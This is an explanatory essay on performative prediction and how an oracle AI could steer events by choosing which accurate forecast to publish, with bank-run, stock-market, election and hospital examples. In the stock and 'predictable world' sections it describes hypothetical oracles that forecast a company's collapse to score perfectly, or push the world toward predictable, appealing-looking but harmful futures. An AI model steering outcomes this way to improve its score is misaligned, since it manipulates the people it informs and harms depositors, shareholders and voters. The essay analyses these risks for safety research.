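# Stories of Oracle AIs That Steer Events by Choosing Which Accurate Forecast to Publish

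## How can an accurate forecast cause what it forecasts?

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. Many of the useful questions concern the future, such as whether a bank will fail, who will win an election, or what a share will cost in March. People who work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend) have written short stories about oracles in which things go wrong in a similar way. The oracle's forecasts are accurate, and people act on them. But more than one forecast would have come true if the oracle had published it, so the choice of forecast determines what happens.

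Publishing a forecast can change whether it comes true. A forecast that is true while unpublished may become false when ten thousand people read it, and a false one may become true. The stories use this effect to cast doubt on the idea that more accuracy makes an oracle safe. Oracles were supposed to be safer than AIs that act in the world, which can do damage before anyone notices, because people can check an oracle's answer, ignore it or ask something else before they act. On that view, the main danger is a wrong answer, and the remedy is more accuracy.

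In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani called an unpublished forecast a private prediction and a published one a public prediction, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). The difference doesn't matter to an astronomer, but it can be the main difficulty in forecasting what people will do, because they can react to a published forecast.

### A solvent bank that fails

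The standard example is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948), sets it in 1932 at an imaginary Last National Bank. One Wednesday the bank's president notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, although their payday is Saturday. A false rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. No bank can pay all its depositors at once, so each withdrawal brings the bank closer to insolvency, and the growing queue persuades people who had ignored the rumour. By the end of Thursday the bank has failed. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit.

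Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) considered "false" too narrow. Suppose police believe an unruly crowd is violent and attack it, and the crowd fights back. The question of whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand may have no answer. But if the crowd would have gone home had the police held off, then the belief that it was violent helped to produce the violence. Biggs therefore included arbitrary beliefs as well as false ones, where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality.

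This test separates two easily confused properties of forecasts. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after it has been published and people have reacted. A self-consistent forecast is also self-fulfilling if it would have been wrong had nobody published it. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is self-consistent but not self-fulfilling, because the sun would have risen anyway. A published forecast that the Last National Bank will fail is self-fulfilling.

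Publishing a forecast that would have come true can also make it false, and such a forecast is called self-defeating. Harel's *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) quotes a much-used example that the philosopher Roger Buck gave in 1963. An agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and turn their land over to other uses, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise slightly. Similarly, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when a navigation service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to it and fill it.

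How much the audience has to believe a forecast is still disputed. Harel objects to definitions based only on whether publication changed a forecast from false to true or the reverse. In one example, a scientist forecasts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear next year, and the number is too high. Newspapers then report on the forecast as a curiosity, and the extra reports make it right. Harel would exclude such cases because nobody believed or disbelieved the forecast. The looser definition seems more useful for judging an oracle, since a trading program that sells whenever a published number crosses a threshold can move a market without believing anything.

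Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved in a self-fulfilling prophecy must get the order of cause and effect wrong. The depositors, for example, conclude that the bank was unsound all along. Merton noticed that forecasters make the same mistake when they point to the collapse as proof that they were right from the beginning. A good track record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster only observes events. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, makes the point statistically. A forecaster can influence events so that they look like random draws from its own published probabilities. Anyone who had only the record of forecasts and outcomes might take it for an excellent predictor with no influence on events.

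### The theorem of 1954

To count the different forecasts about a bank that would come true if published, we need a rule that gives what will happen, or how likely it is, after someone publishes a forecast p. This rule is called the response function, R(p). A forecast is self-consistent when p = R(p), and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. R is flat for the sunrise, because no announcement affects whether the sun rises. It slopes down for the wheat glut and up for the bank run.

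It was once doubtful whether any forecast about society could satisfy that equation. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it was about. A forecaster who corrects for the public's reaction seems to face an endless regress, because the public then reacts to the corrected number and makes it wrong too. In an invented version of the wheat case, let the chance of a glut be 100% minus whatever chance the newspapers print. If they print 20%, growers plant freely and the chance becomes 80%. If the newspapers then correct their forecast to 80%, growers hold back and the chance becomes 20%. Repeating these corrections never produces an accurate forecast, but printing 50% at the start would have, because the chance of a glut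 would then be 50%.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, showed that at least one self-consistent forecast exists if the response function is continuous and the forecast and outcome both stay within the same bounded range. Continuity means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that ordinary calculus is enough when the forecast is a single number.

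Their picture of Simon's argument is a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. A diagonal from bottom left to top right marks every point where forecast and outcome agree. A second line shows the outcome for each forecast. It starts on the left edge, at the height of the outcome when the forecast is 0, and reaches the right edge without the pencil lifting or leaving the square. Because this line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, if R(p) is the outcome when forecast p is published, R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, and a continuous quantity cannot get from one side of zero to the other without passing through it.

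In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) argue that Buck misread this proof as describing a series of corrections that shrink until the forecaster catches up with the public. In the invented wheat case, the corrections never shrink, yet 50% is still self-consistent. The theorem establishes that such a number exists, but finding it is a separate and hard problem. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) observes that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief gives a different self-consistent value.

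Perdomo offers a way around this when there are many forecasts to make. The forecaster publishes a forecast, observes what follows, adjusts its rule and repeats, then finally picks at random among the rules it has used. It doesn't need to know the response function, and in the cases Perdomo works out, its average errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials. This could suit a school system with thousands of pupils, but not a forecast about a single bank, which allows only one trial.

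The cosmologist John D. Barrow objected to the assumption of continuity in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, arguing that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to choices because they are discrete. This is strictly true of a head count, since a bank with 10,000 depositors can lose 4,000 of them or 4,001, but nothing in between. But if the head count follows a continuous curve to within a rounding error, then some forecast is correct to within a rounding error, which is accurate enough for a forecaster. Barrow's objection is also weaker against forecasts of a probability, because a probability can vary smoothly even when the event either happens or doesn't.

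A real jump is a bigger problem, and jumps occur wherever people act on a cut-off. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of graduating without help and a 70% chance with it, and help goes to everyone with a forecast below 50%. Any forecast below 50% brings help and makes the chance 70%, while any other forecast leaves it at 40%, so no single number is accurate.

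In Perdomo's own example, the true chance is always one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher, so every published forecast is wrong by exactly one point. A forecaster can get around this by choosing at random between 50% and slightly over 50%. Its forecasts then match the outcomes on average, but they are useless because they explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

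Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found further exceptions in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In this model, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating predictions have, in principle, at least one correct alternative.

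The oracle stories mostly have the opposite problem of too many self-consistent forecasts. The 1954 proof doesn't limit how often the pencil line crosses the diagonal. A line that only falls crosses it once. A line can cross several times only if a higher forecast of an event makes the event more likely over at least part of the range. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, as drivers do when avoiding a jam. The place to look for more than one self-consistent forecast is among trackers.

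Any story with two self-consistent forecasts must also meet a demanding condition, which is that the audience responds very strongly to what is published. If 5% and 95% are both self-consistent, then replacing one with the other in the newspaper has to shift the real chance by the full 90 points. If each extra point in the forecast moves the real chance by less than a point, only one self-consistent forecast is possible. Meeting this condition doesn't make the forecast outcomes desirable, since p = R(p) can hold for a ruined bank as well as for a sound one.

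### Grading two forecasts about one bank

In a hypothetical version of Merton's bank example, with illustrative numbers, an oracle replaces the rumour and publishes the chance that the bank will fail this month. If the published chance is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is 50% or more, they run and the true chance is 95%. They also stay calm if the oracle publishes nothing.

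Publish 5%, and the chance is 5%. Publish 95%, and it is 95%. Both forecasts are self-consistent, but only the 95% forecast is self-fulfilling, because it would have been wrong in the drawer. (This response function jumps at 50%, so the 1954 theorem doesn't cover it. Continuity is enough to secure a self-consistent forecast, but some response functions have one without it. Replace the jump with an even ramp from 40% to 60%, and a third self-consistent forecast appears, at 50%.)

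Which of the two would a forecaster publish if its makers had trained it purely for accuracy? That depends on how they grade it. A common method is squared error. Count the outcome as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, take the difference between outcome and forecast, and square it. Lower is better. A forecast of 5% earns an error of 0.0025 if the bank survives and 0.9025 if it fails. In general, when the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected squared error comes to

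(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero when the forecast is honest. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is. It is zero when the outcome is certain and peaks at 0.25 when the odds are even. If the forecast does not affect q, the forecaster cannot reduce that uncertainty and does best by reporting the true chance. If the chance of failure were fixed at 5%, an honest forecast would have an expected error of 0.0475, and a forecast of 10% would raise it to 0.05. A proper scoring rule is any way of grading forecasts that gives honesty the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome.

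That proviso fails at Merton's bank because the forecast changes q, so the forecaster can influence the uncertainty. Publishing 5% gives an expected error of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Publishing 95% gives 0.95 × 0.05, which is also 0.0475, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast. If the oracle publishes 5% for each of a hundred such banks in separate towns, about five fail. If it publishes 95% for each, about ninety-five fail, and the oracle's expected score is the same.

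Something other than accuracy then has to break the tie, perhaps a quirk of training or the order in which the software tries candidate answers, and the depositors' savings depend on it. A system steers when its choice of forecast affects which outcome occurs, whether or not it aims at that outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how a predictor can reduce its errors either by learning the world as it stands or by steering it into a state where errors are smaller.

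A small change to the example makes the score favour one forecast over the other. Suppose the panic is more thorough, so that publishing a chance of 50% or more raises the true chance of failure to 99% instead of 95%. The self-consistent forecasts are now 5%, with an expected squared error of 0.0475, and 99%, with an expected squared error of 0.0099, about a fifth as much. A system that has learned to minimise squared error would therefore publish the forecast that closes the bank. The score favours whichever self-consistent forecast leaves less doubt about the outcome, whether or not that outcome is failure. If calm depositors had brought the chance of failure down to 1% while panic left it at 95%, the system would have published the 1% forecast.

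The forecaster in this example does best by publishing a true number, because the response function is flat on either side of 50% and a small misstatement would not make the outcome more certain. Where the response function slopes, a slightly false forecast can score better than any true one.

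## Could an oracle crash a stock by predicting the crash?

Three of the oracle stories take place in the stock market, where people act on forecasts within minutes. In each, an oracle forecasts a price and traders make the forecast come true. The stories differ in who reads the forecast and how the oracle learned to make it, and these differences affect how plausible each story is.

The most drastic story comes from *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind paper that draws AI training methods as diagrams of cause and effect. In the story, an online system forecasts share prices, and its score depends on the price after people have traded on its forecast. It forecasts that a certain stock will be worth nothing in a week. If traders trust it enough, the company quickly goes bankrupt, and the system gets a perfect score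 for accuracy.

The blog post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, describes a highly trusted oracle that could accurately forecast either a rise or a fall in prices. People buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, so prices move as predicted. Hudson and Treutlein worry about how the oracle chooses between the two forecasts. Getting it to choose the one that is better for humanity would require giving an AI good values, a problem that people had hoped to avoid by building oracles. The post also mentions real betting markets on whether a particular person will find a research or romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either could affect who gets in touch.

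*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical model that has learned from past share prices and news articles. Its users ask for a stock's price a year from now and trade on the answer, and the model is aware of this. It might then settle on forecasting a decline, because the forecast would cause a sell-off that lowers the price as predicted.

| Story | Who sees the forecast? | How far do they trust it? | Does scoring follow the trades? | Does the system know its influence? |
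|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless in a week (Everitt and colleagues) | Traders | Enough to ruin the company | Yes | Yes, by assumption |
| Rise or fall (Hudson and Treutlein) | Buyers and sellers in general | Highly | No, it learned from past data | Left open |
| Price in a year (Hubinger and colleagues) | The model's own users | Enough to trade on it | No, it learned from past data | Yes |

The two "yes" entries in the last column are assumptions. Everitt and colleagues treat the system as an agent that knows its situation and maximises its score, because they think this predicts the behaviour of capable systems well. They add that a system trained on answers that its own output does not affect would keep answering as if it had no influence, even if it later gained some. Hubinger and colleagues are less sure of this. Past prices contain no case in which the model's own forecast moved the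 market, so training on them neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking its influence into account.

If the users of a private model together manage a few million dollars, their trades will barely affect a large company's stock price, however much they trust the model. So the story about the price in a year also works only if the users are rich or numerous, or if outsiders copy their trades.

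### Why would it choose zero?

Even if a forecast of zero would come true, an ordinary forecast might be almost as accurate. Whether zero scores better depends on how certain the collapse is. Suppose a share costs $50 and a forecast of $50 for next week typically misses by $3, giving an expected squared error of about 9. If publishing a forecast of zero were certain to bankrupt the company, that forecast's error would be 0, and a system that minimised squared error would publish it.

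But if the company survives and the share is back at about $50 by the end of the week, the forecast of zero has a squared error of about 2,500. Even a 1% chance of survival adds 25 to the expected error, which is more than the ordinary forecast's total. Zero is the better choice only if the company's chance of failing is above roughly 99.6%. For a share that costs $2 and typically moves by 50 cents in a week, the threshold falls to about 94%. The story is therefore much more plausible for a company already close to collapse than for a healthy one.

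If traders trusted the oracle as much as the story requires, ordinary prices would also be easier to forecast. Traders convinced that the share will cost $50 next week will buy it at $48 and sell it at $52, which keeps it near $50 until news arrives. A forecast of $0 then has an advantage over a forecast of $50 only to the extent that news could still move the price away from $50.

A common answer is that extreme outcomes are easier to predict. A share price cannot fall below zero, and little moves it once shareholders have no claim on anything of value. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result about probability forecasts. If an event has several self-consistent forecasts, one that lies between two others never has the best expected score under a proper scoring rule that never lets a dishonest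 forecast tie with the honest one. This is because the expected score of an accurate forecast, plotted against the probability, forms a bowl-shaped curve, whose highest point on any stretch is at one end.

Their example is a bank run with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected squared error is 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.09 for each of the other two. The two extremes tie, as the 5% and 95% forecasts did at Merton's bank, so the theorem supports the claim that extreme forecasts score well, but not that forecasting a disaster scores better than forecasting its absence.

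Unlike probabilities, share prices have a lower limit but no upper one, and the lower limit, zero, is the worst outcome for shareholders. This is some reason to worry about zero in particular. But good news can also hold a price steady. When a company agrees to a cash takeover at $60 a share, its shares usually trade slightly below $60 until the deal closes, and they move very little if the deal looks safe. An oracle that could cause either a collapse to zero or a takeover would gain about as much accuracy from forecasting the takeover.

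Which forecast an oracle publishes also depends on whether it maximises its score. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of an event with two self-consistent forecasts, 80% and 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score would publish 80%, the less uncertain of the two, while one that just reports the probabilities it has estimated would not favour either.

### From a falling price to a predictable world

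Hubinger and colleagues use the stock example to introduce a much larger danger. A model that maximises the accuracy of a single answer does best with a forecast that is both self-consistent and stable. A forecast is stable if many causes push towards the outcome it predicts, so that no small accident can prevent it. Such a model can therefore score higher by making the world more predictable. Hubinger and colleagues argue that highly predictable worlds are not generally good, since dead humans are easier to predict than live ones.

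It is hard to see how a share price forecast would get many people killed. An oracle scored on one stock gains only from making that stock predictable, and it can influence events only through how readers respond to its forecast. The argument is more convincing for an oracle that answers broad questions about the distant future, or for one that would accept a worse score today to get easier questions later, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues raise separately.

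Readers' reactions may offer less protection here than they seem to. If an oracle forecasts that a plan will end in catastrophe, people will probably drop the plan, and the forecast will be false. The forecasts that stay accurate after people read them should therefore mostly look good. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this gives the model an incentive to search for predictable futures that look good to readers, and people are poor judges of complicated situations far in the future. Hudson and Treutlein are somewhat less worried. They say that a forecast has to look good enough for people to go along with it, and that if there is a limit to how strongly people can act on a forecast, making it look even better doesn't help the oracle.

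In a market, a forecast can also come true when nobody wants the outcome. Suppose a share costs $50 and a trusted oracle forecasts $40. All the shareholders would prefer the price to stay at $50, but someone with 100 shares can avoid a $1,000 loss by selling before the price falls, and keeping the shares wouldn't stop the fall. The shareholders are in the same position as Merton's depositors. Both papers use this kind of case to show that people can have good individual reasons to bring about an outcome that none of them wants.

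### Betting against the oracle

Each of those sales needs a buyer, and a buyer who has read the forecast will not pay $50 for a share that will soon cost $40. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, argues that a public forecast cannot keep offering an easy profit, because traders would increase their bets until their own trades moved the price enough to remove it. Noguer i Alonso calls this argument a heuristic, and it assumes that traders can increase their bets without limit or cost.

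How trading affects an oracle's forecast depends on what the oracle predicts. If a trusted oracle announces on Friday that a $50 share will cost $55 in a week, traders may bid the price up to nearly $55 that afternoon, and the forecast can still come true. But if it announces that the price will rise *during* the following week, the whole rise may happen on Friday, leaving the forecast wrong. The story in which either a rise or a fall would be correct therefore works better for forecasts of a price level than for forecasts of later movements.

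Traders who make their own estimate of the company's value are a bigger obstacle to the forecast of zero. If its cash, buildings and business are worth $40 a share after debts, $5 is a bargain whatever the oracle has published. Selling shares also takes no money out of the company, because the cash passes between traders. A bank is more fragile because depositors can withdraw its cash. For an ordinary company to fail within a week, the forecast would also have to frighten lenders, suppliers or customers. That could happen to an airline that needs a new loan this month, but is much less likely for a company without debts.

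Still, traders can't always bet against a crowd. Noguer i Alonso notes that a profitable opportunity can persist because it is too risky, ties up too much capital, or takes so long to pay off that an investor can't survive the losses in the meantime. A trader who buys at $20 because the company is worth $40 can be right and still go broke if the price falls to $5 first.

An influential forecast can also make itself false by changing how much money an industry has to invest. Suppose an oracle with Warren Buffett's reputation among investors forecasts poor returns for private equity firms, which mostly buy companies that do not trade on the stock market. Investors respond by investing less, and at first the forecast seems correct because the value of these firms drops. But with less money to spend, the firms invest only in their best prospects, and their average return rises. Investors now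 have a reason to doubt the oracle, although it may have been right about what would have happened if it had not published the forecast.

This works best when the forecast affects new money, because selling existing shares leaves a company with as much to invest as before. The firms must also be able to tell their good prospects from their bad ones. Testing the idea on real returns would be difficult, because the risk of private companies is hard to measure and many other things affect their returns. If the pattern occurred regularly, investors would presumably learn to sell after such a forecast and buy again early, until the pattern disappeared. A company that goes bankrupt within the week, as in the story from Everitt and colleagues, has no time to recover this way.

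### Measured effects on prices

An accident in September 2008 came close to the forecast of zero. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) describes how an old newspaper article about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online without a clear date. A summary reached users of Bloomberg's financial information service at about 10:53 a.m. on a Monday, when the company's shares cost $11.85. By 11:00 they had fallen to $3.00, 76% below the previous day's close.

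Traders began to bet against the news almost immediately. The price was back to around $8 by 11:07, when Nasdaq halted trading, although Bloomberg did not report United's denial until 11:16. (An attentive reader could have noticed that the article gave United's share price as 97 cents.) Trading resumed at 12:30, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day.

Carvalho and colleagues estimated what United's share price would have been without the article, using a model based on the wider stock market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil. The model explained about 40% of the variation in United's returns. The actual price was still more than two standard deviations below the estimate after three trading sessions and didn't catch up until the seventh day. The researchers found no support in the data for any of the explanations they considered for the delay, such as difficulty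 in trading the shares and concern about the health of banks in the week before Lehman Brothers failed. Shares in four other large American airlines fell by 25.6% to 31.8% at their lowest points that Monday and closed down 2.5% to 5.3%.

A forecast of zero for the following Monday would have missed by about $12. The false report of bankruptcy didn't bankrupt the company, even in a month when borrowing was unusually hard. But the correction came within half an hour. If a trusted oracle had stood by its forecast all week, lenders might have reacted too, and the price might have stayed down longer.

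Carvalho and colleagues also cite studies of articles that were not false. In 2001, Huberman and Regev showed that a front-page story in the *New York Times* greatly affected the share price of EntreMed, a biotechnology company, more than five months after *Nature* and a less prominent *Times* article had reported the same discovery. This suggests that prominence alone can move a price. In 2007, Tetlock found that very negative language in a *Wall Street Journal* column about the market predicted lower returns on the Dow Jones index over the next few days, followed by a reversal.

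In a more recent case, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario on Sunday 22 February 2026, dated June 2028, in which AI replaces large numbers of office workers. In the scenario, unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls by 38% (Fortune, 2026). The firm had clearly stated that it was not making a prediction, as DePorre (2026) noted in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*. On Monday the Dow Jones index lost 800 points. IBM fell by 13%, its worst day since 2000, and the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9% (*The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, 2026).

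Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the scenario might be part of the cause. The evidence for this is much weaker than in the United case, because these reports don't estimate how prices would have moved without the scenario, and tariff news came out on the same day. Comparing the companies Citrini named with similar ones it left out would be a better test. By Thursday the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. An oracle's bleak forecast would probably attract rebuttals too, and traders who believed the rebuttals would have a reason to buy.

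Laboratory markets allow cleaner tests because the experimenter decides how forecasts affect prices. *Machine Spirits* (2026) adapts a 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues, replacing the human participants with AI agents. In the original, groups of six people forecast the price of an imaginary share for 50 periods, and a computer set the price based on their average forecast. Each person's pay fell with the square of their forecast error and reached zero at an error of 7. Participants knew that the share paid an average dividend of 3 per period and that the interest rate was 5%, which together imply a value of 60. Even so, large bubbles formed in five of the six groups, and prices rose to as much as fifteen times that value before crashing.

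The computer added the dividend to the average forecast and divided the sum by 1.05, so 60 is the only forecast that comes exactly true when everyone makes it. If everyone keeps forecasting 100, though, the price comes to about 98, and they lose only about 7% of their pay for the error. A wide range of shared forecasts is therefore nearly correct. An oracle whose forecasts governed such a market could publish 60 or 100 and look accurate either way. But the experiment builds in the trust that the oracle stories need, because the computer turns all forecasts into trades and nobody can bet against them.

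AI traders may be prone to similar bubbles. *TwinMarket* (2025) describes a simulated market of AI traders in which early optimism led to more buying and higher prices. The higher prices increased the optimism, and prices moved further from what the companies were worth. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found that people and older language models such as GPT-3.5 followed trends, with large swings in price, when higher forecasts raised the price. Neither clearly did so when higher forecasts lowered the price, and in experiments with that rule, groups of people quickly settled on the price implied by the fundamentals.

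## Could a published forecast decide an election?

A trader who thinks an oracle is wrong about a share can profit by betting against the forecast, and the bet moves the price back towards its old level. Elections have no such correction, because a voter who distrusts a forecast has only one vote and earns nothing by casting it against the crowd.

Herbert Simon's 1954 paper, one of the two that proved self-consistent forecasts exist, was about elections. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that it dealt with bandwagon and underdog effects, in which some voters switch to the candidate they expect to win or to the one they expect to lose, respectively. Either effect could make a pollster's forecast wrong. The question for the oracle stories is whether forecasts of two different winners could both be right.

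In an invented election between A and B, 47% of voters will choose A and 45% will choose B, whatever anyone publishes. The other 8% react to the forecast. If nobody publishes one, they split evenly and A wins 51% to 49%. The table shows what happens when an oracle names a winner, and how the result changes if A has a bigger lead or the 8% prefer underdogs.

| Committed voters | How the other 8% react | Result if the oracle names A | Result if the oracle names B |
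|---|---|---|---|
| A 47%, B 45% | Bandwagon | A wins 55–45 | B wins 53–47 |
| A 51%, B 41% | Bandwagon | A wins 59–41 | A wins 51–49 |
| A 47%, B 45% | Underdog | B wins 53–47 | A wins 55–45 |

If committed voters are almost evenly split, bandwagon voters can elect whichever candidate the oracle names, so either forecast would be right. If candidate A leads by ten points among committed voters, bandwagon voters who make up 8% of the electorate can't overturn that lead, and only a forecast of A can be right. A real electorate may also contain underdog voters, who partly cancel out the bandwagon voters. The oracle can then accurately forecast either winner only if bandwagon voters outnumber underdog voters by more than the leading candidate's margin among everyone else.

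If all 8% are underdog voters, predicting a win for either candidate makes the other one win. The oracle can still forecast the vote share correctly if these voters react gradually. Suppose they split evenly when the oracle gives A 50%, and the share of them voting for B grows steadily as that figure rises, until all of them vote for B at 51%. A forecast of 50.2% for A is then correct, because it causes a fifth of the possible shift to B, which lowers A's share from 51% to 50.2%.

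### Elections on a knife-edge

Eight per cent is a lot of voters to have no stronger preference than backing the winner. If only 1% behave this way, an oracle can choose the winner only where the rest of the electorate is within a point of a tie. This is the main reply to stories in which an oracle picks a government. Some political forecasts are self-fulfilling, but mostly in contests that were already close, where a small push from the forecast leads to a result that might well have happened without it.

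The reply is right that an oracle could rarely choose a winner, but a small push can still have large consequences. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) points out that Hillary Clinton lost Pennsylvania by 0.7%, Michigan by 0.2% and Wisconsin by 0.8% in 2016, and those three states decided the presidency. An oracle might also favour the same side in every close race, which luck doesn't do. If some quirk of training inclined it to forecast wins for incumbents whenever a forecast of either result would come true, the effect would add up over hundreds of close races.

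An oracle that maximised its accuracy would tend to name whoever was already ahead. In the nearly even contest with bandwagon voters, suppose that events on the day typically move A's share by about two points (a standard deviation of two, on a bell curve). With no forecast, A would win about 69% of the time. If the oracle backs A, A wins about 99% of the time, and if it backs B, B wins about 93% of the time. The expected squared error of these published probabilities is about 0.006 for the forecast favouring A and 0.06 for the one favouring B, so the oracle would back A. A would probably have won anyway, but the forecast cuts B's chance of winning from 31% to about 1%.

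That makes a story about a stolen election less likely than one in which the forecast settles an open election. The exception is when the forecast reaches people who might join B's bandwagon but misses those who might join A's. Backing B could then give the more certain result.

### Staying at home

Voters can also react to a forecast by not voting, and the best evidence concerns this reaction. In a standard model that Riker and Ordeshook published in 1968, a person votes when P × B + D > C, where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look settled reduces P for readers on either side.

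Westwood and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, they showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Some read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote, and others read the equivalent probability, an 87% chance of winning. On average, the first group expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while the second expected a landslide of 64.6%. About one in twelve of those who saw only the probability seems to have mistaken it for a vote share.

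Readers also discounted the forecast, putting the candidate's chance of winning at about 70% after reading that it was 87%. A real oracle's audience might do the same and so respond less strongly, which would make it harder for two different forecasts to each come true if published.

In the second experiment, 1,171 people each started with $15 and played five rounds of a game on a randomly chosen team. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't, and voting cost $1. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a probability of winning, both of which the researchers had picked at random. A probability 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 5.1%), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9%. The vote shares had no detectable effect.

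The game leaves out most reasons for voting, including duty and caring who governs. In the Senate experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote whichever projection they saw, although they could say so without voting. Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Morton and others, which found that turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when they voted after the release of exit polls. But exit polls report votes already cast, so they are stronger evidence of the result than a forecast. In American field experiments, telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, while postcards had no detectable effect, perhaps because nobody read them.

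Who stays at home matters most for the oracle stories. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that supporters of the leading and trailing teams reacted differently. If 6.9% of each side's supporters stay at home, a candidate with 51% of the vote still gets 51%. But if only the leader's supporters see the forecast, the leader's 51 voters out of every 100 fall to about 47.5, while the other side keeps its 49, and the leader loses.

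Westwood and colleagues suspect that something like this hurt Clinton in 2016, because forecasting websites had mostly left-leaning audiences and Democrats were unusually confident of an easy win. They can't show that it changed the result. If it did, the forecasts were self-defeating, whereas those in the stories help bring about what they predict. An oracle that understood that a confident forecast can keep the favourite's voters at home would publish a more cautious number.

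Evidence that people switch candidates is harder to interpret. In a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often talked to others about their vote. This is a bandwagon effect, but it hurts candidates who were going to lose anyway. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes a continuing dispute over whether leaders usually widen their lead or runners-up usually close it. The answer may depend on the country, and on whether voters are reacting to opinion polls or to real results from districts that voted earlier. Because even the direction of the effect is in doubt, there is little basis for assuming a bandwagon strong enough for a forecast to decide who wins, except in the closest races.

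### Dating markets and cancer wards

An election depends on how millions of people react to a forecast, and most of them have already made up their minds. A forecast could have much more influence where only a few people need to react. An extreme case is the betting markets Hudson and Treutlein mention on whether a named person will find a partner. One reader can settle the question by deciding whether to send a message.

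Suppose that someone has a 40% chance of finding a partner this year if there is no prediction market on it. Because strangers react to the market price, a price of either 70% or 15% might turn out to be about right. The effect should be strongest before a first meeting, because an hour's conversation gives much better evidence than a price set by a few dozen bettors. A low price could also prompt friends to arrange introductions, a kind of underdog effect. In such a small market, the person concerned could raise the price by betting about as much as a dinner costs. An experimenter could measure these effects by opening markets on many volunteers and showing the prices to only half of their acquaintances.

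Hospitals are a more serious example, because some of them turn forecasts into rules. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and reserves treatment for patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the treatment now goes to patients who don't benefit from it instead of those who would.

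A hypothetical example shows why the model still looks good. Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive that long with it and 20% without. The centre used to treat everyone, so the model learned to forecast 60% for the first group and 40% for the second. The centre now treats only patients with a forecast of at least 50%, so survival in the fast-growing group falls from 40% to 20%.

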